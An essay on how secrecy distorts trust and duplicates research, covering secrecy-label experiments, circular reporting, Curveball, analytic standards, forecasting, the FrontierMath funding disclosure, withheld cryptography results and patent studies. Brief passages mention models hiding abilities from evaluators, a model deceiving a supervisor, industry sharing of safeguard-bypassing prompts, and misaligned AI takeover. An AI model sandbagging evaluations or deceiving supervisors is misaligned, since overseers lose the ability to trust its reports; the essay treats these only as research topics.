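In the first experiment, according to the press article *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), researchers recruited 97 Americans online and asked them to play a State Department adviser. Each participant read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each of four foreign politicians, for example that he had handled a border dispute well but seemed to be a crook. The researchers told some participants that the unfavourable facts were classified and the favourable ones public, and told others the reverse. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they would recommend supporting each politician. The average was 2.53 (mildly against)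 when the unfavourable facts were labelled classified and 3.01 (neutral) when the favourable ones were.

In the second experiment, 56 students compared two real policy papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru, one written by the State Department and the other by the National Security Council. For each student, only one paper carried a stamp showing that it had once been secret. Students gave the Council's paper an average of 8 out of 11 for quality when it had the stamp and 6.89 when it didn't. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports combined averages for the two papers of 7.46 with the stamp and 6.93 without. If the two groups of students were about the same size, these figures imply that the State Department's paper scored roughly 7 either way. Nearly all the effect would then have come from the Council's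 paper, and with so few students it is hard to say why.

The third experiment used a 1978 Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. According to the researchers' account, quoted in *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013), people who believed the memo had been secret thought it was more useful, important and accurate. They also thought the Council had acted more wisely in relying on it.

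A commenter on Richey's post, who signed as Dick Heuer, objected that nobody had shown such trust to be a mistake. He was apparently Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote a standard book on the psychology of analysis. Readers of Schneier's post gave two reasons the trust might be sensible. Officials may write more frankly when they expect privacy, and the author of a secret paper can use every public source as well as the secret ones.

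The objection is a good one, because the experiments show that a secrecy label changes how people judge the same text, but not that the label is a poor guide to quality. How good a guide it is depends on how selectively officials use it. Suppose they mark 60% of their sound memos secret and 30% of their weak ones. The label then doubles the odds that a memo is sound. If they mark 95% of the sound memos and 90% of the weak ones, the label barely changes those odds. Overclassification can therefore leave people trusting a label that is almost useless as a guide to quality.

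The participants were also laypeople judging obscure subjects, so they had little else to judge by. Evidence from people with training is mixed. In 2019, Pedersen and Jansen tested intelligence students and working professionals using invented scenarios. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) reports that these participants gave secret information more weight than open-source information, but that the effect disappeared when the problem was less complex.

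Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, found that a secrecy label had no such effect on professional analysts. The analysts saw only descriptions of the information, including ratings of source reliability and report credibility based on a NATO standard. Perhaps the label didn't matter, even to people who couldn't read the reports themselves, because the ratings gave them something better to rely on. Someone who receives a confidential memo about an AI company usually has no such rating, and the subject is often complex, so she may be more swayed by the memo's confidentiality than those analysts would have been.

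Officials can sometimes gain credibility by revealing only part of a secret. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), which reports two survey experiments with nationally representative samples, found that people supported covert action more after a message from unnamed officials than after one from an identified source. The paper attributes this to people inferring that the action was likely to succeed. Anonymous remarks by AI company staff might have a similar effect on readers, though the experiments did not involve AI.

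### Three reports from one source

Suppose a rumour spreads that a company's unreleased model can complete a month-long research project without help. A programme officer at a foundation thinks the rumour has a 10% chance of being true. A journalist, a policy analyst and a former colleague then each tell her they heard it from inside the company. She thinks each report is four times as likely if the rumour is true as if it is false.

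To update her estimate, she can convert 10% into odds of 1 to 9 and multiply by 4 for each independent report:

1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9.

Odds of 64 to 9 are a probability of 64/73, or about 88%. But if all three people heard the rumour from the same engineer at the same dinner, she has only one report, and should multiply by 4 only once:

1/9 × 4 = 4/9.

That is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%, so she would be nearly certain of something that is probably false. Analysts call it circular reporting when one source reaches a reader by several routes and the reader counts it as several sources. This can happen even if the journalist, the analyst and the colleague all repeat exactly what they heard.

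Often she won't know whether the reports are independent. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that they share a source, and that any source would report the rumour 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. It is tempting to split the difference between 88% and 31%, which gives about 59%. The right answer is lower. The chance of hearing all three reports is

½ × 0.8³ + ½ × 0.8 = 0.656 if the rumour is true, and

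½ × 0.2³ + ½ × 0.2 = 0.104 if it is false.

The first figure is about 6.3 times the second, so her estimate should rise only to about 41%. Three people are very unlikely to pass on the same false rumour independently, but one mistaken engineer can easily mislead all three. Agreement among reports is therefore some reason to suspect a shared source.

Private channels make it harder to detect when separate accounts share a source. Several news outlets covered the dispute over OpenAI's economic research, but they told readers that they were retelling WIRED's investigation. Under the Chatham House Rule, two guests at different meetings can each repeat what a speaker said about a new model, but neither may reveal who the speaker was or where that person works. A programme officer who hears both accounts cannot tell whether they came from the same speaker.

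Intelligence agencies give a source a code name or number and use it in every report, so readers can see that two reports came from the same person without learning who that person is. AI institutes could do something similar. Two institutes could also give their sources' names to someone they both trust, who would say only whether the names matched. They would need the sources' permission to share the names, at least for anything said under the Chatham House Rule.

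### Curveball

A code name helps little unless it comes with the source's track record. An Iraqi chemical engineer who reached Germany in 1999 told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in truck-mounted laboratories. The Americans knew him as "Curveball". In March 2005 a presidential inquiry, usually called the WMD Commission, explained how his story had passed through the US government.

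German officials would not let the Americans question Curveball directly, but passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports based on them. In October 2002 the US agencies said with high confidence in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the alleged mobile laboratories to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion. The Commission concluded that Curveball had made up his story and that nearly all the intelligence about the laboratories came from him. In a 2011 interview with the Guardian, he admitted that he had lied.

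Several people had reasons to doubt him before the war, but they worked in different places.

| Who | What they knew about Curveball |
|---|---|
| German intelligence | Found him difficult to handle, and in 2002 one of its representatives told a CIA official that he had suffered a breakdown and might be inventing things |
| The one American official who met him before the war | Thought he seemed hungover and was surprised by his good English, because the Germans had said he didn't speak it |
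| The Defense Intelligence Agency's collectors | Distributed his reports but did not consider it their job to check his truthfulness |
| The CIA's European division | Heard the German warning and questioned his reliability |
| The CIA's weapons analysts | Heard some of the doubts, but found his technical details plausible |
| Powell and most readers of the estimate | Did not know of the serious doubts |

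Officials later disagreed about how far up the CIA the warnings went. The division's head said he had raised them with senior colleagues, but the agency's director and deputy director said they did not remember hearing them.

The estimate also cited other human sources, which made the story look corroborated. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of these sources, a defector put forward by an Iraqi exile group, was a fabricator. But it had not recalled his report, so analysts began using it again that July. The Commission also criticised the president's daily intelligence briefings for repetition that gave the impression of many supporting reports when there were very few sources.

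A hundred reports from one man can reveal contradictions or add detail, but they are not a hundred independent tests of his honesty. Readers of the estimate had even less chance of catching the error because they saw the finished analysis, not the operational messages in which people had recorded their doubts.

Publishing his claims might have exposed him sooner. After the invasion, investigators spoke to his former colleagues and learned that his employer had dismissed him in 1995, before many of the events he claimed to have seen. But those colleagues lived under Saddam Hussein and could hardly have contradicted him publicly. If he had been telling the truth, publicity could also have endangered his family. It would have been better to share the doubts within the government, with everyone who read the conclusion.

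### Standards for sources and confidence

American intelligence agencies adopted written rules for their analysts after the September 11 attacks and the Iraq failure. The main ones are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007 and took its current form in 2015. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, appointed an ombudsman to check reports against the rules. According to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, the directive requires objectivity, political independence, timeliness and good tradecraft, and divides tradecraft into nine standards. Analysts have to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and keep evidence separate from assumptions and judgements. They also have to consider alternative explanations and say when they have changed their minds.

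Directive 206, which covers sourcing in more detail, says analysts have to cite their sources and describe what affects their quality, such as a source's motives, access to the events and possible bias. It also calls for summaries of the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole. Such a summary for the mobile laboratories would have shown that the case depended almost entirely on one man whom American analysts had not been able to question.

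Directive 203 also separates probability from confidence. "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Confidence describes how solid the basis for a judgement is, and the directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. An analyst might base a 60% estimate that a company will release a model by June on one rumour or on five years of release dates. The next piece of news should change the estimate much more if it rests on the rumour.

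*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) splits confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ about it, and how much new information could change the judgement. The survey experiments included 223 national security officials, whose views of high-stakes decisions depended on each part in a different way. An AI company that says a model's catastrophic risk is low could report on all three. Its test results might be reliable, but its staff might disagree widely about what they mean, and an experiment due next month could overturn the conclusion. Anyone deciding whether to wait a month would need to know about that experiment.

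These rules are hard to follow. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe a study by Irwin and Mandel in which 41 intelligence analysts often confused probability with confidence. Reviewers who grade a report against the tradecraft standards also need to work in groups of at least three, because one person's grade is not reliable. Even a report that meets every standard can be wrong. For example, an analyst could have correctly described Curveball as an eyewitness with technical training, even though his account was false.

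The rules also help only people allowed to read the report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy and Error Correction in Open Source Intel* points out that agencies often withhold even analysis based entirely on public information, which leaves fewer people able to find and correct its errors. AI companies could publish a sourcing summary without publishing the sources. For instance, a company could say that its conclusion rests on two internal tests and a survey of 16 employees, and that nobody outside the company has repeated either test. METR's list of redacted evidence at Anthropic was a partial version of this.

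### Does secret access improve forecasts?

Outsiders would have a good reason to trust people with secret evidence if those people regularly made better predictions. The measured accuracy of intelligence forecasts is better than the Iraq case might suggest. In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel and the former intelligence official Alan Barnes published a study of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. They were mainly too cautious, so events they called fairly likely happened more often than their stated probabilities implied. According to van Gerwen and colleagues, the analysts were more overcautious in the forecasts that mattered most to policy.

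The Canadian study can't show how much secret information contributed, because the analysts also used public information and nobody answered the same questions without the secret information. A forecasting tournament that the US government's intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015 came closer. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it with volunteers who had only public information. In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages and other secret data.

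The usual measure of accuracy in such contests is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it occurs. Lower scores are better, so doing 30% better could mean an average of 0.14 instead of 0.20.

Much of the famous 30% seems to come from how the forecasts were combined, so the figure doesn't show that talented amateurs beat analysts by that much. *Comparing Top Forecasters and Domain Experts*, a 2022 review by the researchers Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, found that the underlying comparison was between the project's best method of combining forecasts and a prediction market that intelligence analysts used among themselves. In a prediction market, people trade on outcomes and the price serves as the group's forecast. The project's method instead gave more weight to people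 with good records and pushed the combined forecast further from 50%. When the project's forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts.

Even a tie is striking, because the analysts had access to secrets and the volunteers did not. But the analysts' market had little trading, and the analysts may not have looked up classified material before each forecast. The questions also needed answers that everyone could later verify, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. Secrets probably help less with those questions than with locating a missile. The tournament is good evidence that classified access gives no large, general advantage in political forecasting, but weak evidence about questions whose answers depend on a secret fact.

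Researchers also disagree about how the analysts' prediction market compares with ordinary intelligence reports. Stastny and Lehner claimed in 2018 that the market was significantly more accurate. Most reports don't state a probability for every question, so five analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Mandel (2019) replied in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* that these estimates closely tracked the five analysts' own opinions, so the estimates may not have measured the reports at all. The five analysts' personal forecasts were about as accurate as the market, and slightly more so after they read the reports. The reports may have helped a little, but the study wasn't designed to test that.

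More information can also increase confidence without increasing accuracy. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer described an experiment in which eight experienced horse-racing handicappers predicted the results of past races using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts about each horse. On average their predictions got no better, but the handicappers became steadily more confident. An AI company employee who has read 40 internal memos will know more than outsiders about a model the company plans to release next month. There is much less reason to think the memos help her predict employment in 2035, although they may well make her more confident in her forecast.

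### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

A claim about AI can look independently tested when outsiders don't know who paid for the test. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. The leading models at the time solved fewer than 2%. Epoch kept most of the problems private so that developers couldn't train models on the answers.

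On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Epoch updated its paper at the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Its contract with OpenAI had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying, and the arrangement attracted wide attention only in January 2025, after a LessWrong user wrote about it.

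Epoch then explained that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch was preparing a separate set that OpenAI would not see. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, personally believed OpenAI's score was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation.

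In April 2025 Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3, which scored about 10%. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December 2024, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The score is long out of date, but the episode is still useful because outsiders in December could not have known which questions to ask.

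Keeping FrontierMath's problems private improved the test because it stopped them from leaking into training data. Secrecy about the funder didn't improve the test, and it led readers to treat OpenAI's result and Epoch's benchmark as more independent of each other than they were, much as the programme officer did with her three reports. Epoch could have named the funder from the start without revealing any of the problems. A set of problems that the funder never saw would have provided better protection than a verbal agreement about training, because outsiders can't check whether a company has kept such an agreement.

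### Two cryptography announcements in one week

Anthropic's lattice cryptography research of 30 November 2026 gave outsiders evidence to examine, but the US agencies' announcement two days later did not. Anthropic's results, found by an internal Claude model, filled four papers. Three supported the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth described a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The work it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but far more slowly than exponentially. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical quasi-polynomial formula gives around 10^30 steps, whereas doubling the work with each unit of size gives around 10^301.

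Readers did not have to trust Anthropic or its model about the mathematics, because the papers came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But a bank can't tell from a correct proof whether it should worry. A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group addressed that question in an initial assessment published in November. The panel found that the attack did not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. It expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it had also assessed the results and remained confident in those standards.

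On 2 December US officials urged organisations to switch to newer encryption faster because of the unpublished discoveries, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The AI companies and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre backed them up, but this may not amount to three separate confirmations. The companies had told the American agencies, and the British centre had learned of the discovery it vouched for from its American partners. The centre's statement was a second check only if British cryptographers worked through the attack themselves instead of relying on the American analysis. It is unclear from the public statements which they did.

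The best reason for withholding these discoveries is that they concern algorithms already in use. Nobody has a quantum computer powerful enough to run Anthropic's attack on real systems, so publishing it gave defenders time without giving attackers much they could use. If an ordinary computer can exploit the other weaknesses, publishing the method would help every capable attacker immediately, while hospitals, banks and governments might need months or years to replace their software and equipment. Replacing them also wouldn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. Even naming the algorithms would show attackers where to look, whereas a warning without details at least lets defenders start work.

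This reason justifies withholding the method, probably for as long as many important systems remain exposed, but officials could still say how many cryptographers examined the claim, whether they worked separately, and when the agencies will next consider publication. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of the technical report, a short string calculated from its text. When the report came out, anyone could confirm that it was the document the agencies held in December 2026, unless the discoveries undermine the fingerprint method itself. The fingerprint would not prove that the claim was true, but it would stop anyone from quietly improving the claim later.

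Until then, ordinary organisations mostly have to trust what they receive, as van Gerwen and colleagues say of threat intelligence generally. How much trust they need depends on what they are deciding. Suppose a bank would pay an extra $2 million to switch its encryption a year early, and would lose $100 million if an attacker exploited the weakness during that year. Switching early is worthwhile if the bank thinks an attack is more than 2% likely, so it can reasonably follow the officials' advice while doubting much of what they say. A legislator who wanted to restrict AI models because of the same discoveries would need stronger evidence, because the restriction could seriously harm many people if the officials had overestimated the danger.

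## How much effort is duplicated?

Secrecy affects what people work on as well as what they believe. A researcher who can't see a withheld result may spend months duplicating it without ever learning that it already existed. The people who have the original may recognise her work when she publishes it, but they have usually promised to say nothing.

Public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, was invented in secret and then again in public. James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that it was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks devised a practical version in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea independently in 1976, and three researchers at MIT described a system much like Cocks's the following year. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997, so for two decades an outsider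 counting duplicated research in cryptography would have missed this important case.

Probably few hours of work were duplicated, because only a handful of people worked on the problem on either side. The delay may have done more harm, since other people could have started building on Cocks's method about four years earlier. The second discovery was also useful, because it gave the public a method that GCHQ was keeping secret.

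### Repetition and replication

Some repetition is valuable, because a team that knowingly repeats an experiment can catch a mistake in the first one or show that the result holds for a different model. Navaie found that ten alignment papers cited no independent replications, so the field may need more deliberate replication.

Repeated work provides little of that benefit while it stays hidden. If two companies separately find that a test for deception works, neither gains confidence from the other's result, because nobody compares them. If both later publish, their work counts as replication, and perhaps unusually good replication, since neither team could copy the other's assumptions.

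A simple search shows how much coordination can matter. Suppose ten approaches to a problem look equally promising but only one works, and five teams can each try two. If they share their plans, they can divide up the list, cover all ten approaches and be certain of finding the answer. If they choose at random without talking, each team has an 80% chance of missing the right approach, so the chance that at least one team finds it is

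1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

On average, they try fewer than seven different approaches, and more than three of their ten attempts repeat another team's work.

Sharing failures helps less than sharing plans. Suppose the teams keep their plans private but announce their failures after each has tried one approach, so that nobody tries a failed approach again. Their chance of success rises only to about 77%, because several teams may still choose the same approach at the same time.

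Real teams don't choose at random. They overlap more if everyone prefers the same fashionable idea, and less if they have different skills. An attempt can also fail because of bad execution. If a team that tries the right approach succeeds only half the time, dividing up the list gives a 50% chance of finding the answer, while choosing at random gives 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The advantage of coordination falls from 33 percentage points to 9, because a second team trying the right approach may succeed where the first failed.

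### Dead ends that rivals hide

Competing teams may have a reason to hide their failures. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that start on the same risky line of research, which may lead to a valuable product or a dead end. Each firm can switch to a safer project with a smaller reward, which only one of them can win. Everyone sees a success, because the winner patents it, but a firm that discovers a dead end can switch without telling anyone. Its rival then wastes time on the risky line instead of competing for the safer reward.

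Silence can also make a firm give up on a good idea. Let μ₀ be the initial chance that the risky line will succeed, and let λ be the rate at which the rival makes discoveries. If the rival has announced nothing by time t, it may have found nothing, or it may have found a dead end and kept quiet. A firm that has found nothing itself should therefore lower its estimate to

μₜ = μ₀ / (1 + (1 − μ₀)λt).

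Akcigit and Liu chose numbers for their model that resemble drug development. The risky line has a 17% chance of success, and the stronger firm makes discoveries at a rate of 6.5% a month. After 36 months of silence, the weaker firm's estimate of that chance falls to about 6%, and it switches to the safer project, though possibly nobody has found a problem with the risky one.

| Average in the drug example | Firms hide dead ends | Firms share what they find |
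|---|---|---|
| Research on risky lines per successful drug, both firms combined | 14.9 years | 11 years |
| Cost per successful drug | $499 million | $382 million |
| Time the weaker firm spends on a dead end its rival has already found | 9.6 months | None |
| Time the stronger firm spends on one | 11.4 months | None |

The total loss is 12% to 13% of the value the firms could have created by sharing. The loss is 12% when the safer project's net return is only $1, because even a tiny return gives a firm a reason to keep its rival away from that project.

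These figures come from a model with two firms and assumed chances of success, not from measurements of real waste. The model also doesn't let firms return to a line of research they have left. Akcigit and Liu also describe an open collaboration, the mathematician Timothy Gowers's Polymath Project, in which 27 people worked on a problem on his blog. They made more than 800 mathematical comments, including many false starts, and solved a more general version of the problem in 37 days, but nobody knows how long the same people would have taken separately.

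In the model, the two firms would share their dead ends if a third party collected a deposit from each and paid whichever firm reported one. Akcigit and Liu don't present this as a practical scheme. A similar arrangement might be easier in AI safety, where groups have less to gain from misleading one another than drug companies do, but have little reason to spend a week describing a project that didn't work. One foundation often funds several groups working on similar problems, and it could pay each to write up its failures.

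### What patent records show

The best measurements of duplication come from patents, because examiners compare each application with earlier inventions. Before November 2000, an American patent application stayed secret until the patent office granted it, which took about three and a half years on average. A new law then made publication after 18 months the default.

Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, used the law's start date as a natural experiment. An invention filed the day before the law took effect could stay hidden for years, while one filed a day later would normally be published after 18 months. The researchers counted how often examiners later rejected other people's claims for overlapping with each invention. If early publication helps inventors avoid duplication, inventions filed after the change should lead to fewer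 rejections.

Among 17,382 patents that were filed within a month of the change and had no applications abroad, those filed after it caused about 10% to 13% fewer rejections in the United States and 5% to 10% fewer in Europe than those filed before. Two other methods also showed reductions, some as small as 3%. Inventors who did not seek foreign protection could opt out of early publication, and about 15% did. Lück and colleagues compared those patents with similar ones from before the law and found no clear change, as one would expect if publication caused the reductions.

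But fewer rejected claims do not necessarily mean less duplicated research. An inventor might finish her research, discover an earlier application and decide not to file her own. The examiner would have one fewer duplicate to reject, but the inventor would already have done the work. Lück and colleagues think that, at a minimum, the law saved inventors, lawyers and examiners millions of hours of work. If it also redirected research, it could have saved billions of dollars a year, though they expect the true figure to be lower. They saw no fall in research spending, which could mean that firms moved the money to new projects or that firms saved little.

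Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 American applications with European applications for the same inventions, which the European office had always published after 18 months. After the law changed, the American patents received 14.7% more citations from later inventions over ten years. Overlap fell between nearly identical patents and rose between distant but related ones, which suggests that inventors avoided work others had already done and borrowed more from neighbouring fields. Hegde and colleagues found no fall in patenting, although 26 Nobel laureates had opposed early publication because they thought it would harm inventors. The firms whose inventions the law revealed soonest increased their research spending.

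These studies measure the effect of publishing about two years earlier, so they probably understate what is lost when work is never published. Patents also give inventors legal protection after publication, while an AI company that publishes a safety technique often has no such protection and may therefore lose more by publishing.

The American government also imposed a much stricter form of secrecy during the Second World War, when the patent office ordered the inventors named in more than 11,000 applications to keep their work secret. It lifted most of the orders together in November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 might stay secret for only a few months. Gross (2022) used this difference in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*.

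Among inventors who did not work for the government's wartime research agency, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after Gross adjusted for differences between technologies and years. Most of the gap came from citing inventions filed three or four years after the original, and the gap then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on work. Firms that received many secrecy orders also shifted their patenting away from the affected technologies until at least 1960.

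The agency's own contractors showed no such loss of citations. They could ask permission to share secret inventions with suppliers and other trusted people, which may have kept the ideas in use. But they also had a government customer, so controlled sharing may not explain the difference.

Gross measured lost follow-on work rather than duplication, so an inventor who unknowingly repeated a secret invention would not appear in his results as a duplicate. He also found that the policy largely achieved its purpose. New technical words from the secret patents became noticeably more common in books only after the government lifted the orders. Secrecy therefore reduced follow-on work but also provided some protection, at least for inventions that an enemy could have used.

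### The same streets, again and again

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison for AI safety, because the companies use machine learning and compete over safety. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people who worked with data on crashes and near-crashes. All twelve saw benefits in sharing it, but they relied mainly on data from their own organisations, and none used outside crash data to design vehicles. One interviewee said that companies around San Francisco "just collect the same data over and over".

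Companies already blur faces to protect privacy and have tools for handling large files, so the interviewees worried more about what sharing the data would reveal. A competitor might learn how the sensors work, which situations confuse the software, or what features the company is developing. Crash records can also raise questions about legal responsibility. Finding the few dangerous moments in thousands of hours of driving takes so much work that staff regard the finished collection as intellectual property.

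Twelve interviews with people the researchers found through their professional networks can't show how much effort the industry duplicates. Some repeated driving may also be necessary, because companies' cars carry different sensors. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies could add dangerous road situations to a common simulator without revealing how their own software handles them. If one company's car nearly hit a cyclist coming out from behind a bus, every other company could test its software on the same situation without waiting for its own near miss.

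An AI company could similarly withhold a model and its training data but describe a situation in which the model deceived a supervisor. The description may still help an attacker, so the company would have to share some cases only with trusted testers.

### What outside researchers have to guess

*On closed-door AI safety research* warns that outsiders who have to guess what AI companies are studying may repeat unpublished work or neglect a problem that no company has studied.

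Suppose ten university teams are deciding whether to study how models hide their abilities from evaluators. Each thinks there is a 70% chance that a company has already done the work, so all ten choose something else. If no company has done it, nobody studies the problem. A team that went ahead and unknowingly repeated a company's research would at least have produced a result that everyone could read. For important problems, outsiders may therefore do more harm by staying away than by duplicating hidden work.

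The essay makes a similar point in a footnote. Outsiders who repeat secret work can make the results available to every developer, check the company's findings with a different experiment, and show whether they apply to other models. These benefits are a good reason for outsiders to worry less about duplication, but they don't make secrecy efficient, because a team that could read the first result could design a better test of it.

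There seems to be no well-documented case in which secrecy alone led two AI safety teams to do the same work. This is only weak evidence that such duplication is rare, since secret work can stay hidden for a long time, as GCHQ's did for over twenty years. One case from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, comes close. In autumn 2023, Anthropic and a separate group of researchers published papers less than three weeks apart on using sparse autoencoders, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into more understandable parts. But some of the ideas had been public since December 2022, when Lee Sharkey and two colleagues posted early results. The two later papers also studied different models, so they served as a check on each other.

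Private work can also duplicate public work. Beren found that some supposedly dangerous ideas people were guarding were already in print, so those people may have spent time rediscovering them.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Companies can reduce duplication by telling one another what they find, even if they tell nobody else. In June 2026 testimony, the director of the Frontier Model Forum listed its six member firms as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The list leaves out xAI and every Chinese developer.

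The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that members can share three kinds of information under their March 2025 agreement: weaknesses in models, such as a prompt that gets past a safeguard; threats, such as a group trying to break in; and dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. If one company finds a prompt that defeats its safeguards, the other five can test their own models the same day instead of finding the problem separately.

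Those categories describe dangers rather than remedies, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have also exchanged "enhanced safety protocols" and collections of successful attacks. Companies therefore seem to share at least some protective methods. This account comes from the Forum itself, and to judge the value of these exchanges, outsiders would need to know how many reports members exchanged and what members changed as a result.

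Outsiders benefit indirectly if the shared information makes the models they use safer. Governments may learn more, because a developer can choose to brief officials about a new threat or early test results, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2026). An academic trying to avoid repeating a company's work gains much less, since she can't read what the members tell each other. Some of that information should stay private, because a collection of working attacks would be useful to criminals. A list of the general problems that members had already studied would be much safer to publish, and would help her more than a project list, which soon goes out of date.

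A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* noted that some industry groups are powerful and independent while others are publicity exercises, and asked how many staff the Forum had, what its budget was and who its staff answered to. The author agreed that the endorsement of the Forum was too strong without independent evidence, but still thought companies might agree more readily to share research on extreme risks with one another than with the public. If so, the Forum could reduce duplication inside the industry while widening the gap between what companies know and what everyone else knows.

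### When less communication helps

More communication can also lead a whole field to make the same mistake. Suppose a new method works, but any single trial has a 20% chance of making it look useless. If one team tests it first and the other four would drop it after hearing of a bad result, the field abandons a good method 20% of the time. If all five teams test it before comparing results, a majority gets the wrong answer only about 6% of the time. Trials that look like duplication therefore protect the field from one team's bad luck.

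The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem in "The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities" (2007). In his computer model, scientists repeatedly choose between an established method and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses whichever method she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the scientists she hears from. If everyone comes to think the new method is worse, they stop using it, so they get no more evidence that could change their minds.

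When every scientist hears every result, an early run of bad luck can discourage the whole group at once. If the scientists instead form a ring and each hears only from her two neighbours, some are likely to keep testing the new method for longer. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections reached the right answer more often but took longer to agree.

"The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity" (2010) illustrates this with research on stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and were right. If fewer researchers had heard about the 1954 study, more might have kept looking.

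The same paper found that well-connected groups can also avoid settling too early if their members start with strong and varied opinions, because stubborn scientists keep testing ideas that others have dropped. But groups that were both stubborn and poor at communicating did worse, because their disagreements lasted too long. A small AI safety group with strong views that rarely talks to outsiders could have this problem.

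The benefit of limited communication also disappears in many versions of the model. In "In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?" (2017), Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested a wider range of conditions and found that fewer connections made groups noticeably more accurate only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data in each round and two methods of nearly equal quality. When the problem was easier, well-connected groups were about as accurate and reached the answer sooner.

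Only a few people work on some theoretical questions in AI safety, and their evidence is often ambiguous, so it may help if they don't all read the same discouraging memo at about the same time. The argument for limiting who reads a memo is much weaker for testing safeguards, where a team can try an attack thousands of times and quickly see whether it works.

Even in the hard version, Zollman's scientists share their results with someone, and a good method can eventually spread around the whole ring. A company that never publishes is outside the ring, so other researchers can't use its discoveries to correct their mistakes. A funder could preserve variety without secrecy by publishing the disappointing result and paying one team to keep testing the method.

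## What newcomers and outsiders see of the field

A newcomer to AI safety usually starts with public material such as papers, forum posts and the websites of research institutes. All of it may be accurate and still give her a false picture of the field. She might read a strategy essay without seeing the objections that early readers raised to the draft. She might study a research agenda without knowing that its author dropped it two years ago, because researchers seldom publicly announce that they have stopped working on something. She also has to guess how many researchers share the views she reads.

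Suppose 70 of 100 researchers accept the standard account of a danger and 30 reject it. If half of those who accept it write about it, but only a tenth of the doubters do, a newcomer will find 35 essays in favour and 3 against, and may conclude that 92% agree. She may also underestimate agreement. When 90 of the 100 agree about something, most of them see no reason to write about it, so she may find five essays on each side and think the field is evenly split. Company review may skew the record further. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides.

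For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts, because many of the field's opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices. McLean found more opposition to standard views than expected, and the field seemed more split than an outsider might infer. Seven interviewees broadly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. But McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews may exaggerate the split.

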